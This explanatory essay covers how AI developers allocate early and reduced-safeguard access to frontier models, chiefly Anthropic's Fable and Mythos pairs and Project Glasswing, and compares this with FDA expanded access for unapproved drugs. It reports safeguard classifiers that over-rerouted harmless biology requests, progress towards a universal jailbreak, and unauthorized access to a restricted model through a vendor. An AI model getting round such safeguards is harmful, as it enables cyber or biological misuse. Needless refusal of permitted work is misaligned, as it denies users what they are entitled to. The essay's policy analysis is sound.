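# Fair and safe allocation of pre-release access to frontier AI models

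## What early access to an AI model is

Pre-release access to an AI model means that people outside the company that built it can use it before the public can. For years, companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have let a few customers and testers use them before launch. More recently, they have also begun to give approved users versions with fewer restrictions, which the public may never get. In both cases, the company has to decide who gets access. That decision matters for fairness, because access can be worth a great deal to those who have it, and for safety, because some of what these models can do is dangerous if misused.

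On 9 November 2026, the American developer Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos for security work or biomedical research have to apply. Both cost $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it returns, so customers need Anthropic's approval to use Mythos, but not a larger budget.

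### Fable and Mythos

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic described the filters when it launched the first such pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. They are separate AI systems, called classifiers, that screen users' requests. If a classifier flags a request as concerning cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as part of an attempt to train a rival model on Claude's answers, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos customers.

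How much that is worth depends heavily on the customer. Anthropic said that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions on average, so most people would hardly notice whether they had Fable or Mythos. But some uses trigger the fallback more often than others. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an account of outside attempts to test the model, gives a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. In Anthropic's own tests of cyberattack skills, the classifiers were set to block requests outright and kept Fable from making any progress. A security team whose daily work resembles those tests therefore has much more to gain from Mythos than a law firm, which would gain almost nothing.

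The gap also changes over time. Anthropic tuned its first classifiers so cautiously that most biology and chemistry requests went to the weaker model, then loosened them in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Some of the demand for restricted access to Mythos comes from people whose harmless requests trigger the filters, so a developer can reduce that demand by building more precise filters.

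*Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) slightly overstates the case when it describes Mythos 5.2 as the version without the cyber and biology safeguards. Anthropic's September report on the 5.1 pair (Anthropic, 2026) described "more permissive safeguards", and according to the product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company by default keeps 30 days of Mythos traffic for safety monitoring. Anthropic may also loosen safeguards in some fields but not others. In June it planned to give some biologists the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards off and its cyber safeguards still on. Where it removes safeguards, the company relies on vetting, which means checking an applicant's identity, purpose and security before access begins.

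### Three kinds of access

Special access to a model can mean having it before others do, having it with fewer safeguards, or having technical access that goes beyond sending it questions. In practice, someone can have one of these without the others.

Harvey, bolt.new, Shopify and Lovable, four companies that build software on Claude, had access to Claude Opus 4.6 some days before its launch in February 2026. They used the time to decide whether the model was ready for their own customers on launch day. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) shows Harvey's lawyers trying the model on legal tasks and a bolt.new developer fixing a bug that five or more attempts with the previous model had failed to fix. Nothing in the account involves lifted safeguards or access to the model's internals.

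A security team can be in the opposite position. Anthropic's vetting programme offers advanced cyber capabilities on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as well as on Mythos. A team approved for Opus 5.5 months after its launch gets answers that other customers do not, but it has had no early access to the model.

Deeper technical access takes more explaining. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sort it by what a researcher can do:

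- sample from the model, meaning send it prompts and read the output, perhaps with the probability of each word;
- fine-tune it, meaning train it further;
- inspect its internal numbers as it works;
- modify those numbers;
- see background information, such as the training data or earlier snapshots of the model.

Ordinary customers can have some of this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that users could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Those users did not get the model early and were not exempt from its safeguards.

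A "helpful-only" model, a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, doesn't fit neatly into one category. Evaluators want one because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do. Charnock and colleagues classify it as "black-box" access, the shallowest level, because the tester still sees only the model's answers. But it could help a malicious user at least as much as a model with its filters off, and they warn that a dishonest evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack. It seems best to treat it as a research tool that carries the risks of loosened safeguards.

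The grounds for complaint depend on the kind of access. A head start is valuable partly because competitors don't have it, so a company left out can reasonably object even when the model is harmless. Loosened safeguards are useful to a hospital's security team even if every other hospital has them too, and the main reason not to hand them out widely is the risk of misuse. With deep access, the concern is the security of the model itself, since Charnock and colleagues note that someone who can see a model's internal workings is better placed to reverse-engineer it.

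### Who receives it

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) observed in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that research on access had mostly focused on the public and neglected everyone else, including staff, outside testers, safety institutes and governments. In 2026, five groups outside the developer matter most.

| Group | What it typically receives | Why the developer gives it |
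|---|---|---|
| Commercial testers | A nearly finished model, some days before launch | Reports on where the model fails in real work; products ready on launch day |
| Vetted defenders and scientists | A model with cyber or biology safeguards loosened | Repair of software flaws; medical research that the public filters would interrupt |
| Outside evaluators | A model before release, often for days and mostly through prompts and answers alone | An independent check for dangerous abilities |
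| Academic researchers | Credits, user seats or computing time, mostly for ordinary products | Scientific work; research on the models themselves |
| Governments | Time for their own testing bodies to examine a model | Tests that do not depend on the developer's word |

The rows overlap, since the UK AI Security Institute is both a government body and an outside evaluator. It tested Fable 5's filters around the June launch, in what Anthropic called a brief initial window, and made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on any topic. Governments can also take part in a release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic would deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government.

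The academic row differs from the others. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that offer AI access to academic researchers, six of them run by AI companies. Most provide credits or seats; Anthropic alone announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. A chemist with a free seat saves money but gets nothing ahead of the public or beyond what the public can buy. The exception is Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists, which leads to Mythos. Counting all ten as "researcher access" overstates academics' access to the scarce kinds.

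### Eligibility and allocation

Any scheme for giving out places involves decisions about eligibility and allocation. Eligibility is the set of conditions an applicant must meet for the developer to consider their application. Allocation is the choice among eligible applicants when there are too few places for all of them.

Suppose a developer has 100 early-access places for hospital security teams. It could take applications from hospitals in any country but give the places to the 100 that spend the most on its products. The selection would then be unfair even though the entry conditions were fair. Or it could take applications only from American hospitals and draw 100 names by lot, which would give every applicant an equal chance but unfairly exclude hospitals elsewhere. An audit of acceptance rates would probably reveal the favouritism towards big spenders, but it would miss the exclusion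 of hospitals outside the US, because hospitals that cannot apply are not counted as refusals.

Both decisions shaped Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. According to Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Anthropic's existing terms already ruled out firms based in China or Russia, such as Huawei and Kaspersky. Anthropic then picked partners from the remaining firms. Huawei could object to the eligibility rule. Even a good defence of that rule would not answer a European software firm that Anthropic passed over, because that firm would be objecting to how Anthropic chose among eligible firms.

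Developers are fairly open about who is eligible, at least with academics. Nine of the ten programmes Lavinda studied stated at least one condition, and five excluded whole types of institution. The ten features Lavinda coded did not include how a programme chooses among the people who qualify, so the study doesn't show whether developers are equally open about that.

Applicants can fare unequally even after they win a place. Lavinda held an award of 25 seats at a US university whose policy required a review of even free AI tools, and asked the IT service whether supervised students could use the seats with public data. After 18 days, the request had a ticket but no substantive reply. This is a single case, reported by the researcher who was waiting, so it doesn't show how common such delays are. The unequal effect is plausible, though, because researchers at a university that already has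 contracts and reviewers for such tools can start work at once, while the first applicant at a less prepared university has to find out who can approve them after the award period has begun.

### History: staged release, 2019 to 2023

Developers first held back language models by releasing them in stages. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and published only a small version. The online post *Staged release*, quoting OpenAI's report, lists versions with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI left time between releases to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Meanwhile, selected research institutions studied the full model, according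 to MIT Technology Review. So a chosen group already had early access to GPT-2, but to examine the model rather than to profit from it.

By November other groups had released larger models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule, partly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. A staged release works only while the developer controls the model's files. When Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the model's weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

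OpenAI let people use GPT-3 over the internet instead of publishing the model, and a waiting list replaced the release schedule. Applicants filled in a form about their background and why they wanted access. Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API* puts the waiting list at tens of thousands of people, whom OpenAI admitted in batches. OpenAI ended the list in November 2021 and credited its progress with safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). Anthropic gave much the same reason for Fable five years later. The image generator DALL·E 2 went through the same process faster. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the first 200 artists, researchers and trusted users got access in March 2022, and the waiting list ended that September.

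Early access for commercial testers and evaluators took its current form with GPT-4, released in March 2023. Before the launch, selected companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, built products on the model, and outside specialists called red-teamers tried to make it produce harmful output.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. One reason was that auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

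### What changed in 2026

*Staged release* was written after the GPT-2 era but before any model had shown warning signs of dangerous abilities. It argues that releasing models in stages was probably doing little good at the time, because new models were only slightly better than old ones and there was little sudden change to smooth out. It adds that the practice would become more useful once a modest advance could enable catastrophic misuse.

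By April 2026 there was evidence of that kind. Mosk reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve a year earlier. It also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The test networks had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could defeat a well-guarded company. Still, the tests measured an actual ability, whereas OpenAI in 2019 had mostly been guarding against uses it could imagine.

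The wait for wider access has also changed. The full version of GPT-2 was available to everyone after nine months. The general abilities of Anthropic's models have become widely available sooner. Glasswing began on 7 April, and Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on general sale about nine weeks later, on 9 June. However, access to the strongest cyber and biology abilities has continued to require approval through Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

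Organisations with early access now also put the model to practical use. GPT-2's research partners wrote about what it might do, whereas Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in software that they and others run. A company outside the programme may therefore keep running software with flaws that a company inside has found and repaired. A government can also have a say in who gets access. After US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

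## Why places are limited

In late April 2026, Anthropic wanted to let about 70 more organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, and the White House objected. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that officials worried the company had too little computing power to serve more users without hurting the government's use of the model. Anthropic, by contrast, had said it was keeping the list short because it considered Mythos too dangerous for wide release.

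A developer may limit places because it is short of computing capacity, because each extra user adds some risk of misuse, or because it has too few staff to vet and support users. It may also have room for more users but choose, for commercial or political reasons, not to admit them. The actual reason matters because an applicant who would do no harm with the model has a good complaint against some of these reasons but not others.

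### Computing capacity

Serving one more customer uses chips that could have served somebody else. In the May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, Leicht contrasts this with ordinary software, where an extra copy costs the seller almost nothing. Leicht doesn't expect falling prices to solve the problem, because prices fall for last year's abilities while the newest models keep getting more expensive to run.

People disagreed about whether computing capacity was limiting access to Mythos. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names the White House adviser David Sacks among the officials who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, describes sceptics who wondered whether Anthropic was talking about danger to hide that it couldn't meet demand. An Anthropic spokesperson said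 "Compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

Later events mostly support Anthropic. About five weeks after the White House objected to adding 70 organisations, the company added roughly 150. A week after that, it put Fable 5 on general sale. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model and should cost about as much to serve, so a chip shortage cannot explain why Mythos 5 stayed restricted. Capacity may still have been a factor in April. Mythos Preview cost customers more than twice as much as its successors, perhaps because it was more expensive to run.

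Anthropic was short of capacity for Fable itself. It included the model in its subscription plans only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to buy credits until Anthropic had the capacity to restore it. When Fable came back on 1 July, after the US government had interrupted access, it had "50% usage limits", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Both times Anthropic limited how much people could use the model rather than who could use it. That seems right, because a developer can divide computing time. During a shortage, it should offer a harmless applicant less access, or later access, and refuse only when the smallest useful share is still more than it can spare.

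### Misuse risk

A developer can limit places for fear of misuse without suspecting any applicant. Even a power company with honest staff has contractors, shared passwords and laptops that could be stolen, and each new organisation adds more of these risks. The developer is justified in turning away an honest applicant if the risk it brings outweighs the good it would do with the model. A shortage of chips or staff is a weaker reason to turn applicants away, because more chips or more time would fix it.

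Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and were still using it regularly two weeks later. Fortune (2026) traced the access partly to a member of the group who worked as a third-party contractor.

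This is weaker evidence for a short partner list than it first appears, because the group seems to have got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic said it was investigating access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Cutting the list from 50 partners to ten would not have removed that weak point. The group also reportedly kept away from cybersecurity work, so a leak need not lead to an attack, although Anthropic had no control over who got in.

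The harm from a leak also depends on what leaks. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer hosting its own model can monitor use, limit it and revoke access, but can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded. If someone steals a password for Mythos, Anthropic can close the account. Anthropic could not undo a theft of the model's files, but partners who can only send prompts probably add much less to that risk.

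### Staff to vet and support users

The evidence that vetting delays access is indirect. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that each new partner had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access, and that it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. At that spring's pace of about 150 new organisations in eight weeks, reaching even 100,000 would take about a century.

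A week later Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was working on a more standard way to apply for Mythos 5 but had no clear timeline. The planned programme for biologists was to start with a small number of researchers. By November, Anthropic had expanded its verification programmes in both fields. This slow growth may have happened because Anthropic's checks could not keep up with demand, but government objections could also have caused it.

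If a shortage of staff is really what limits places, the developer should make harmless applicants wait rather than refuse them. It can hire more reviewers, and a company that charges a high price for access can hardly claim for long that it lacks the money. It also has to watch which applications its reviewers take first. Large, well-documented firms are the quickest to check, so an overworked team will tend to admit them ahead of smaller applicants, even if nobody intends it.

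### Commercial and political reasons

One commercial reason to withhold a model is distillation, the training of a rival model on its answers. Leicht argues that a developer can't earn back its research costs if competitors copy each model within six months, so he expects stricter identity checks and narrower access. Anthropic presents distillation as a safety problem too, because a copy may lack safeguards. Both concerns apply to firms that might build a rival model, so they aren't reasons to refuse a hospital or a water company.

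Political limits were easier to see in 2026. When Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations. At least at first, this excluded foreign organisations like those Anthropic had chosen for Glasswing a month earlier. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, and spoke of strengthening American leadership in AI.

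A government may block an applicant because it knows of a threat that the developer doesn't. The reason is then misuse risk, and the block should be judged on that basis. Leicht, however, predicts that Washington will eventually use access as a bargaining chip, as it has used intelligence-sharing in trade talks. A foreign hospital could then lose its place over a dispute in which it had no part, and nothing about its own conduct or security could justify the loss.

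### The safety argument for few places

Of all these reasons, misuse risk does the most work in developers' own explanations, so it deserves a closer look. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The model can do grave harm in some hands.
2. The developer can't cheaply tell those hands from others.
3. Safeguards are not yet good enough to prevent the harm whoever the user is.
4. Therefore, few people should have the model.

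Good evidence supports the claim about harm, including the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. Anthropic also found that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit (working attack code) for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, as Axios reported in June. Organisations often take days or weeks to install a fix, so attackers with that ability could strike many of them first. Lee did note outside analysis suggesting that the advance was less fearsome than billed. The relevant harm for access decisions is what attackers could do with Mythos that they can't already do with other tools, and it shrinks as public models improve.

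How hard it is to tell legitimate users from malicious ones depends on the applicant. Anthropic pointed out in June that a security professional and a criminal may type the same question. But a developer often knows more about an applicant than the question they type. It can confirm fairly easily that a national grid operator is what it claims to be, whereas a self-employed researcher who hunts for bugs in the evenings has much less evidence to offer. The difficulty of telling users apart therefore supports caution about unknown applicants more than it supports a short list. It also favours established organisations, whether or not they need access most.

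On 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. On 9 June it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and launched Fable 5. It had some evidence for this, since outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people to find faults) without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule such jailbreaks out, and aimed instead to make them slow and costly enough to catch. Three weeks later, Fable needed a new classifier before it could return. Whether safeguards are good enough depends on the model and the attacks known at the time, so a developer has to keep revising its judgement.

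The case for limiting Mythos 5 has to rest on the harm it could do and the difficulty of knowing who is using it. Weak safeguards can't explain why it remained restricted after June, because Anthropic lifts some of the model's safeguards on purpose.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that keeping the model from most people keeps the ability from attackers. This may be true only for a limited time. In the same 2 June announcement, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

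Anthropic was right that others would catch up, and at least one rival did so early. In May, Leicht described OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as reportedly similar to Mythos. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities. But OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to a limited group, and in September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's conduct does not support the more alarming possibility, a release without safeguards, though OpenAI is only one company and the forecast period has just begun.

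If the forecast is right, restricting Mythos delays attackers by months, and the delay helps only if defenders use it. Refusing a competent defender then does more harm the sooner rival models arrive. Anthropic drew much the same conclusion and used the forecast to explain why it was expanding Glasswing. Toh and Jain's principle is that access should narrow as a model's capability and potential for harm rise. This takes into account the model's danger and how safe it has proved, but not what attackers can get elsewhere. The principle itself also leaves out benefit, although Toh and Jain would take account of legitimate need when giving access to the most capable systems.

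### How many users is too many?

An invented example shows how benefit and risk together could set the number of places. Suppose each added user brings a 0.1% chance of a leak, and a leak would do 10,000 units of harm. Each user then has an expected cost of 10 units. Suppose also that the developer admits the users who would benefit most first, and that the nth user gains 1,000/n units: 1,000 for the first, 500 for the second, and so on. The hundredth user gains 10 units, which just covers the expected cost, so access should stop at 100 users. In general:

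number of places = 1,000 ÷ (chance of a leak per user × harm from a leak)

Safeguards that cut the chance of a leak tenfold, to 0.01%, lower the expected harm to 1 unit per user and raise the limit to 1,000 users. The limit rises just as much if a leak would do a tenth of the harm, perhaps because attackers can already get a similar model from someone else. On these assumptions, the number of places should grow if Anthropic's forecast about its rivals is right.

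Choosing the right users matters much more than choosing exactly the right number of them. Giving access to the best 100 users produces gains of about 5,190 units and expected harm of 1,000, a net benefit of about 4,190. The net benefit would be about 4,000 with the best 50 users and about 3,880 with the best 200, so halving or doubling the right number loses less than 8% of the benefit. If the 100 places went to the users ranked 101st to 200th instead, the gains would be only about 690 units, less than the expected harm of 1,000.

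The example assumes that every user is equally risky. A user with a 1% chance of causing a leak would have an expected harm of 100 units, and would deserve a place only if they were among the ten who benefit most. The example also assumes that every leak is equally harmful, although the first would do most of the damage. If later leaks did no further harm, the limit would rise from 100 users to 111.

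More seriously, the sum leaves out who receives the benefit. A unit of extra profit for a bank counts the same as a unit of protection for a hospital's patients. The people harmed by a leak would mostly be people who never had access, yet a scheme in which 100 rich companies took all the gains and everyone else bore the risk would be acceptable by this sum. The sum also leaves out effects on outsiders. A volunteer who repairs widely used free software protects millions of people who never applied, and part of a trading firm's gain may be its competitors' loss.

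Real developers don't have these numbers. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, observed that decision-makers were very uncertain how much risk they would add by giving a particular audience a particular kind of access. They also warned that too little access does harm, such as slowing safety research and making power over AI more unequal. A developer that counts only the leaks it might cause will set the limit too low.

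### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" (Amodei, 2026, quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers were not up to the standard that more capable models need, and it paused releases until it could improve them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported the pause.

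Johnson's article does not distinguish the release pause from a separate decision to delay training. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the delay of at least six weeks applies to the training of Anthropic's next model. The release pause has no set length and will last until the classifiers are good enough.

The pause is likely to increase demand for early access. Companies left out of Glasswing in April had Fable 5 by June, but a company that wants Anthropic's next model can't know how long it will wait. Amodei's wording covers only general release, so Anthropic could still give a new model to selected organisations in the meantime. If it does, law firms and software companies that would have been content with a public version will have a reason to apply, and they will compete with the security teams that need the safeguards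 lifted. OpenAI's decision in September suggests that these companies can't count on a rival to release a similar model instead.

More demand doesn't always justify more places. In the invented example, a pause that doubled what every user gained from access would raise the limit from 100 to 200. If the new model also doubled the harm from a leak, the limit would stay at 100, even though more applicants would be competing for each place.

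Amodei described Anthropic's delays as "costly", yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have had many reasons for buying, and a day's trading is weak evidence of why Anthropic acted. Still, outsiders can't treat a pause as proof of good faith just because it looks expensive. They could judge it better if Anthropic published the standard its classifiers must meet. This would be in line with Kembery and Reed's proposal that developers commit in advance to the conditions for granting and withdrawing access. Applicants without a place could then estimate how long they would have to wait.

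## How medicine gives out drugs before approval

American patients have been getting unapproved drugs outside clinical trials for decades, mostly through a regulated route called expanded access. A private company decides who can have the drug before it goes on sale, as with an unreleased AI model. Medicine has had much longer to develop rules for this and learn where they fall short. In one well-documented case, a drug company asked outsiders to judge which patients should get a scarce cancer drug.

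### From request to treatment

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, requires a patient seeking an unapproved drug to have a serious or immediately life-threatening disease, no satisfactory treatment left to try, and no way of joining a trial of the drug. The FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026) defines an immediately life-threatening disease as one with a reasonable likelihood of causing death within months, or premature death without early treatment. A disease can count as serious without being fatal if it persistently disrupts daily life.

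A request for a single patient goes through five steps:

1. The patient's doctor judges that the drug is probably no riskier for the patient than the disease, and asks the company for it. Patients can't apply on their own.
2. The company decides whether to supply the drug. The FDA cannot compel it to. A company that agrees usually gives the doctor a letter letting the FDA consult the confidential data it has already filed.
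3. The FDA checks that the possible benefit justifies the risk, that the patient meets the conditions, and that supplying the drug won't hold up its development.
4. An ethics board, usually at the hospital, checks that the patient will understand what is unknown about the drug and that the hospital can treat them safely. One board member can do this for a single patient.
5. The company ships the drug. Whoever filed the application, typically the doctor, must report serious and unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused, and must send the FDA a written summary when treatment ends.

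The FDA has 30 days to object but takes a median of four, according to NYU Langone's *Working Group on Compassionate Use & Preapproval Access Frequently Asked Questions*. In an emergency it can authorise treatment by telephone the same day. The doctor then has five working days to notify the ethics board and 15 to send the FDA the paperwork.

The FDA often knows more about a drug than the doctor does, because it sees confidential results from the company's trials, so it may refuse a request without being able to tell the doctor why. It changes treatment plans more often than it refuses requests. In a sample of 150 proposals that NYU Langone cites, FDA review changed 11%, for example by setting a new dosing schedule or adding safety precautions.

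The rule against impeding trials protects future patients. Most people would rather be sure of getting the drug than enter a trial in which they might get a placebo. If enough of them got it outside the trial, the trial would fill slowly and everyone else would wait longer for an approved drug. The FDA can ask a company how it will prevent this, and can halt expanded access if it is impeding trials. The danger is greatest for rare diseases, where even a series of requests for single patients can leave too few people for a trial. Once the trials are complete, the FDA is willing to consider much broader supply.

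Companies also worry that a very sick patient will do badly on the drug and damage its chances of approval. The FDA's *Expanded Access* page for industry reports a review of more than 10,000 applications, involving over 1,000 commercial development programmes. Reviewers found only two cases in which the FDA had put a programme on hold. The agency also says that it doesn't intend to refuse approval solely because of a bad outcome in expanded access. This reassurance matters for safety because a company that expects to be punished for each report of harm has a reason to refuse every request.

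### What companies must publish

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires a company developing a drug for a serious disease to publish its policy on expanded access. The policy must include a contact, the application procedure, the general criteria for judging requests, the expected time to acknowledge a request, and a link to the drug's public trial record. The company must publish it by the start of the first mid-stage or late-stage trial, or within 15 days after the FDA gives the drug one of its special designations for promising treatments, whichever comes first.

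The duty is modest. *Meeting the Expanded Access Policy Requirement*, from the Reagan-Udall Foundation, which Congress created to support the FDA's work, explains that a company can satisfy it by announcing that it supplies nobody. According to NYU Langone, some companies have not done even that. A published refusal is still useful, because it saves the doctor a week that a dying patient may not have.

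The required contents of a company's policy cover eligibility more than allocation. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a typical policy requires that the patient have a serious condition and that the company have enough of the drug, and it commits the company to treating requests fairly. A company can publish such a policy without explaining how it would choose between two eligible patients if only one course of treatment were left.

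### Requests and approvals

The table shows new applications for single patients, by far the most common kind, from the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*. The latest figures posted are for fiscal year 2023.

| Fiscal year | Requests received | Allowed to proceed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,777 | 1,743 | 98.1% |
| 2020 | 9,242 | 9,201 | 99.6% |
| 2021 | 2,261 | 2,248 | 99.4% |
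| 2022 | 2,396 | 2,353 | 98.2% |
| 2023 | 2,288 | 2,261 | 98.8% |

The jump in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, came mostly from 6,292 emergency requests for biological products. In 2023 the FDA allowed all 770 emergency requests. Of the 27 non-emergency requests it didn't allow, 19 went to its centre for biological products such as vaccines and gene therapies. About one in ten non-emergency requests to that centre failed. There are more patients than requests because a company can also open a programme for a whole group. Before the pandemic, NYU Langone knew of one that had supplied more than 35,000 people.

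The FDA's 99% approval rate leaves out patients whom drug companies turn down, because a request normally reaches the agency only after a company has agreed to supply the drug. In an invented example, 1,000 doctors ask for a drug, companies turn down 700 of them, and the FDA allows 297 of the remaining 300. The approval rate would be 99%, but companies would have refused 70% of the patients. The true share is unknown because the FDA's tables don't count companies' refusals. But Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org for *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) that companies are far more likely than the FDA to say no. Critics in the Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access INDs* also argue that barriers keep vast numbers of patients from asking at all.

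### The Right to Try Act

Others thought the FDA was the obstacle. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian organisation, wrote a model law to let patients bypass the agency. Most states passed some version of it, and a federal Right to Try Act followed in May 2018.

The Act covers patients with life-threatening conditions who have exhausted approved treatments and can't join a trial. The drug must have completed the first phase of human testing, which typically looks for a tolerable dose, often in healthy volunteers, and provides little evidence of whether the drug works. Neither the FDA nor an ethics board has to review the request. The patient must give informed consent, but the Act doesn't specify what the doctor has to explain. It also protects the company from lawsuits. Lisa Kearns and Alison Bateman-House, ethicists at New York University, examined the first 32 state laws of this kind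 and found that 16 let insurers deny hospice coverage to patients using a drug under the law.

Few companies have used Right to Try. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for 2018 to 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. These figures count drugs, so the number of patients could be much higher, but nobody has published it. President Trump has repeatedly said that the law saved thousands of lives, but the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for this. FactCheck.org also cites a survey of 238 community cancer doctors, in which 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% Right to Try.

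The Act left companies free to refuse, and it gave large companies little reason to agree more often. A company that hopes to sell a drug will eventually need the FDA's approval, so it gains little by avoiding the agency now. If the patient is harmed, the company will want to be able to say that the FDA had reviewed the treatment. The law seems to have made more people aware of expanded access, as both a critic and a supporter of Right to Try told FactCheck.org.

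### Unequal access

A company doesn't have to justify a refusal, and when a drug is scarce, it can divide the supply as it sees fit. Some companies hold lotteries, and others decide case by case. *An analysis of common ethical justifications for compassionate use programs* concludes that nothing guarantees a consistent or fair result.

The strongest evidence of inequality concerns which hospitals apply. Citeline's *Expanded Access* reports that academic medical centres submit the vast majority of requests to the FDA's cancer programme, even though the agency runs a service to help any cancer doctor apply. This may be partly because patients who have run out of options move to academic centres. Lack of awareness is probably not the whole explanation, since the survey of community cancer doctors found that most knew about expanded access. NYU Langone suggests that some doctors lack the time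 to do the paperwork, give an unfamiliar drug and monitor the patient afterwards. The FDA's form, which the agency estimates takes 45 minutes, is the smallest part of this work.

There is less evidence about insurance. Most companies give the drug away, and none may charge a patient more than its direct costs. But patients may still have to pay for clinic visits, scans and laboratory tests, according to NYU Langone. That should favour people with good insurance or savings, though it is hard to tell by how much because the FDA's figures don't include patients' insurance, income or race.

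Publicity can change a company's decision. In March 2014 the family of Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old with a dangerous infection following cancer treatment, ran a social media campaign for an antiviral drug that its maker, Chimerix, had refused to provide. At the FDA's suggestion, Chimerix set up a new trial for children and enrolled him. He recovered from the infection and went home, though he died several years later. A family with no following would probably not have got the same result, but the new trial was open to other children as well as Josh. Campaigns don't always succeed in time. Andrea Sloan, a cancer patient, drew national attention in 2013 after a company refused her request for its drug. Another company agreed to supply its own drug, but she died before she could use it.

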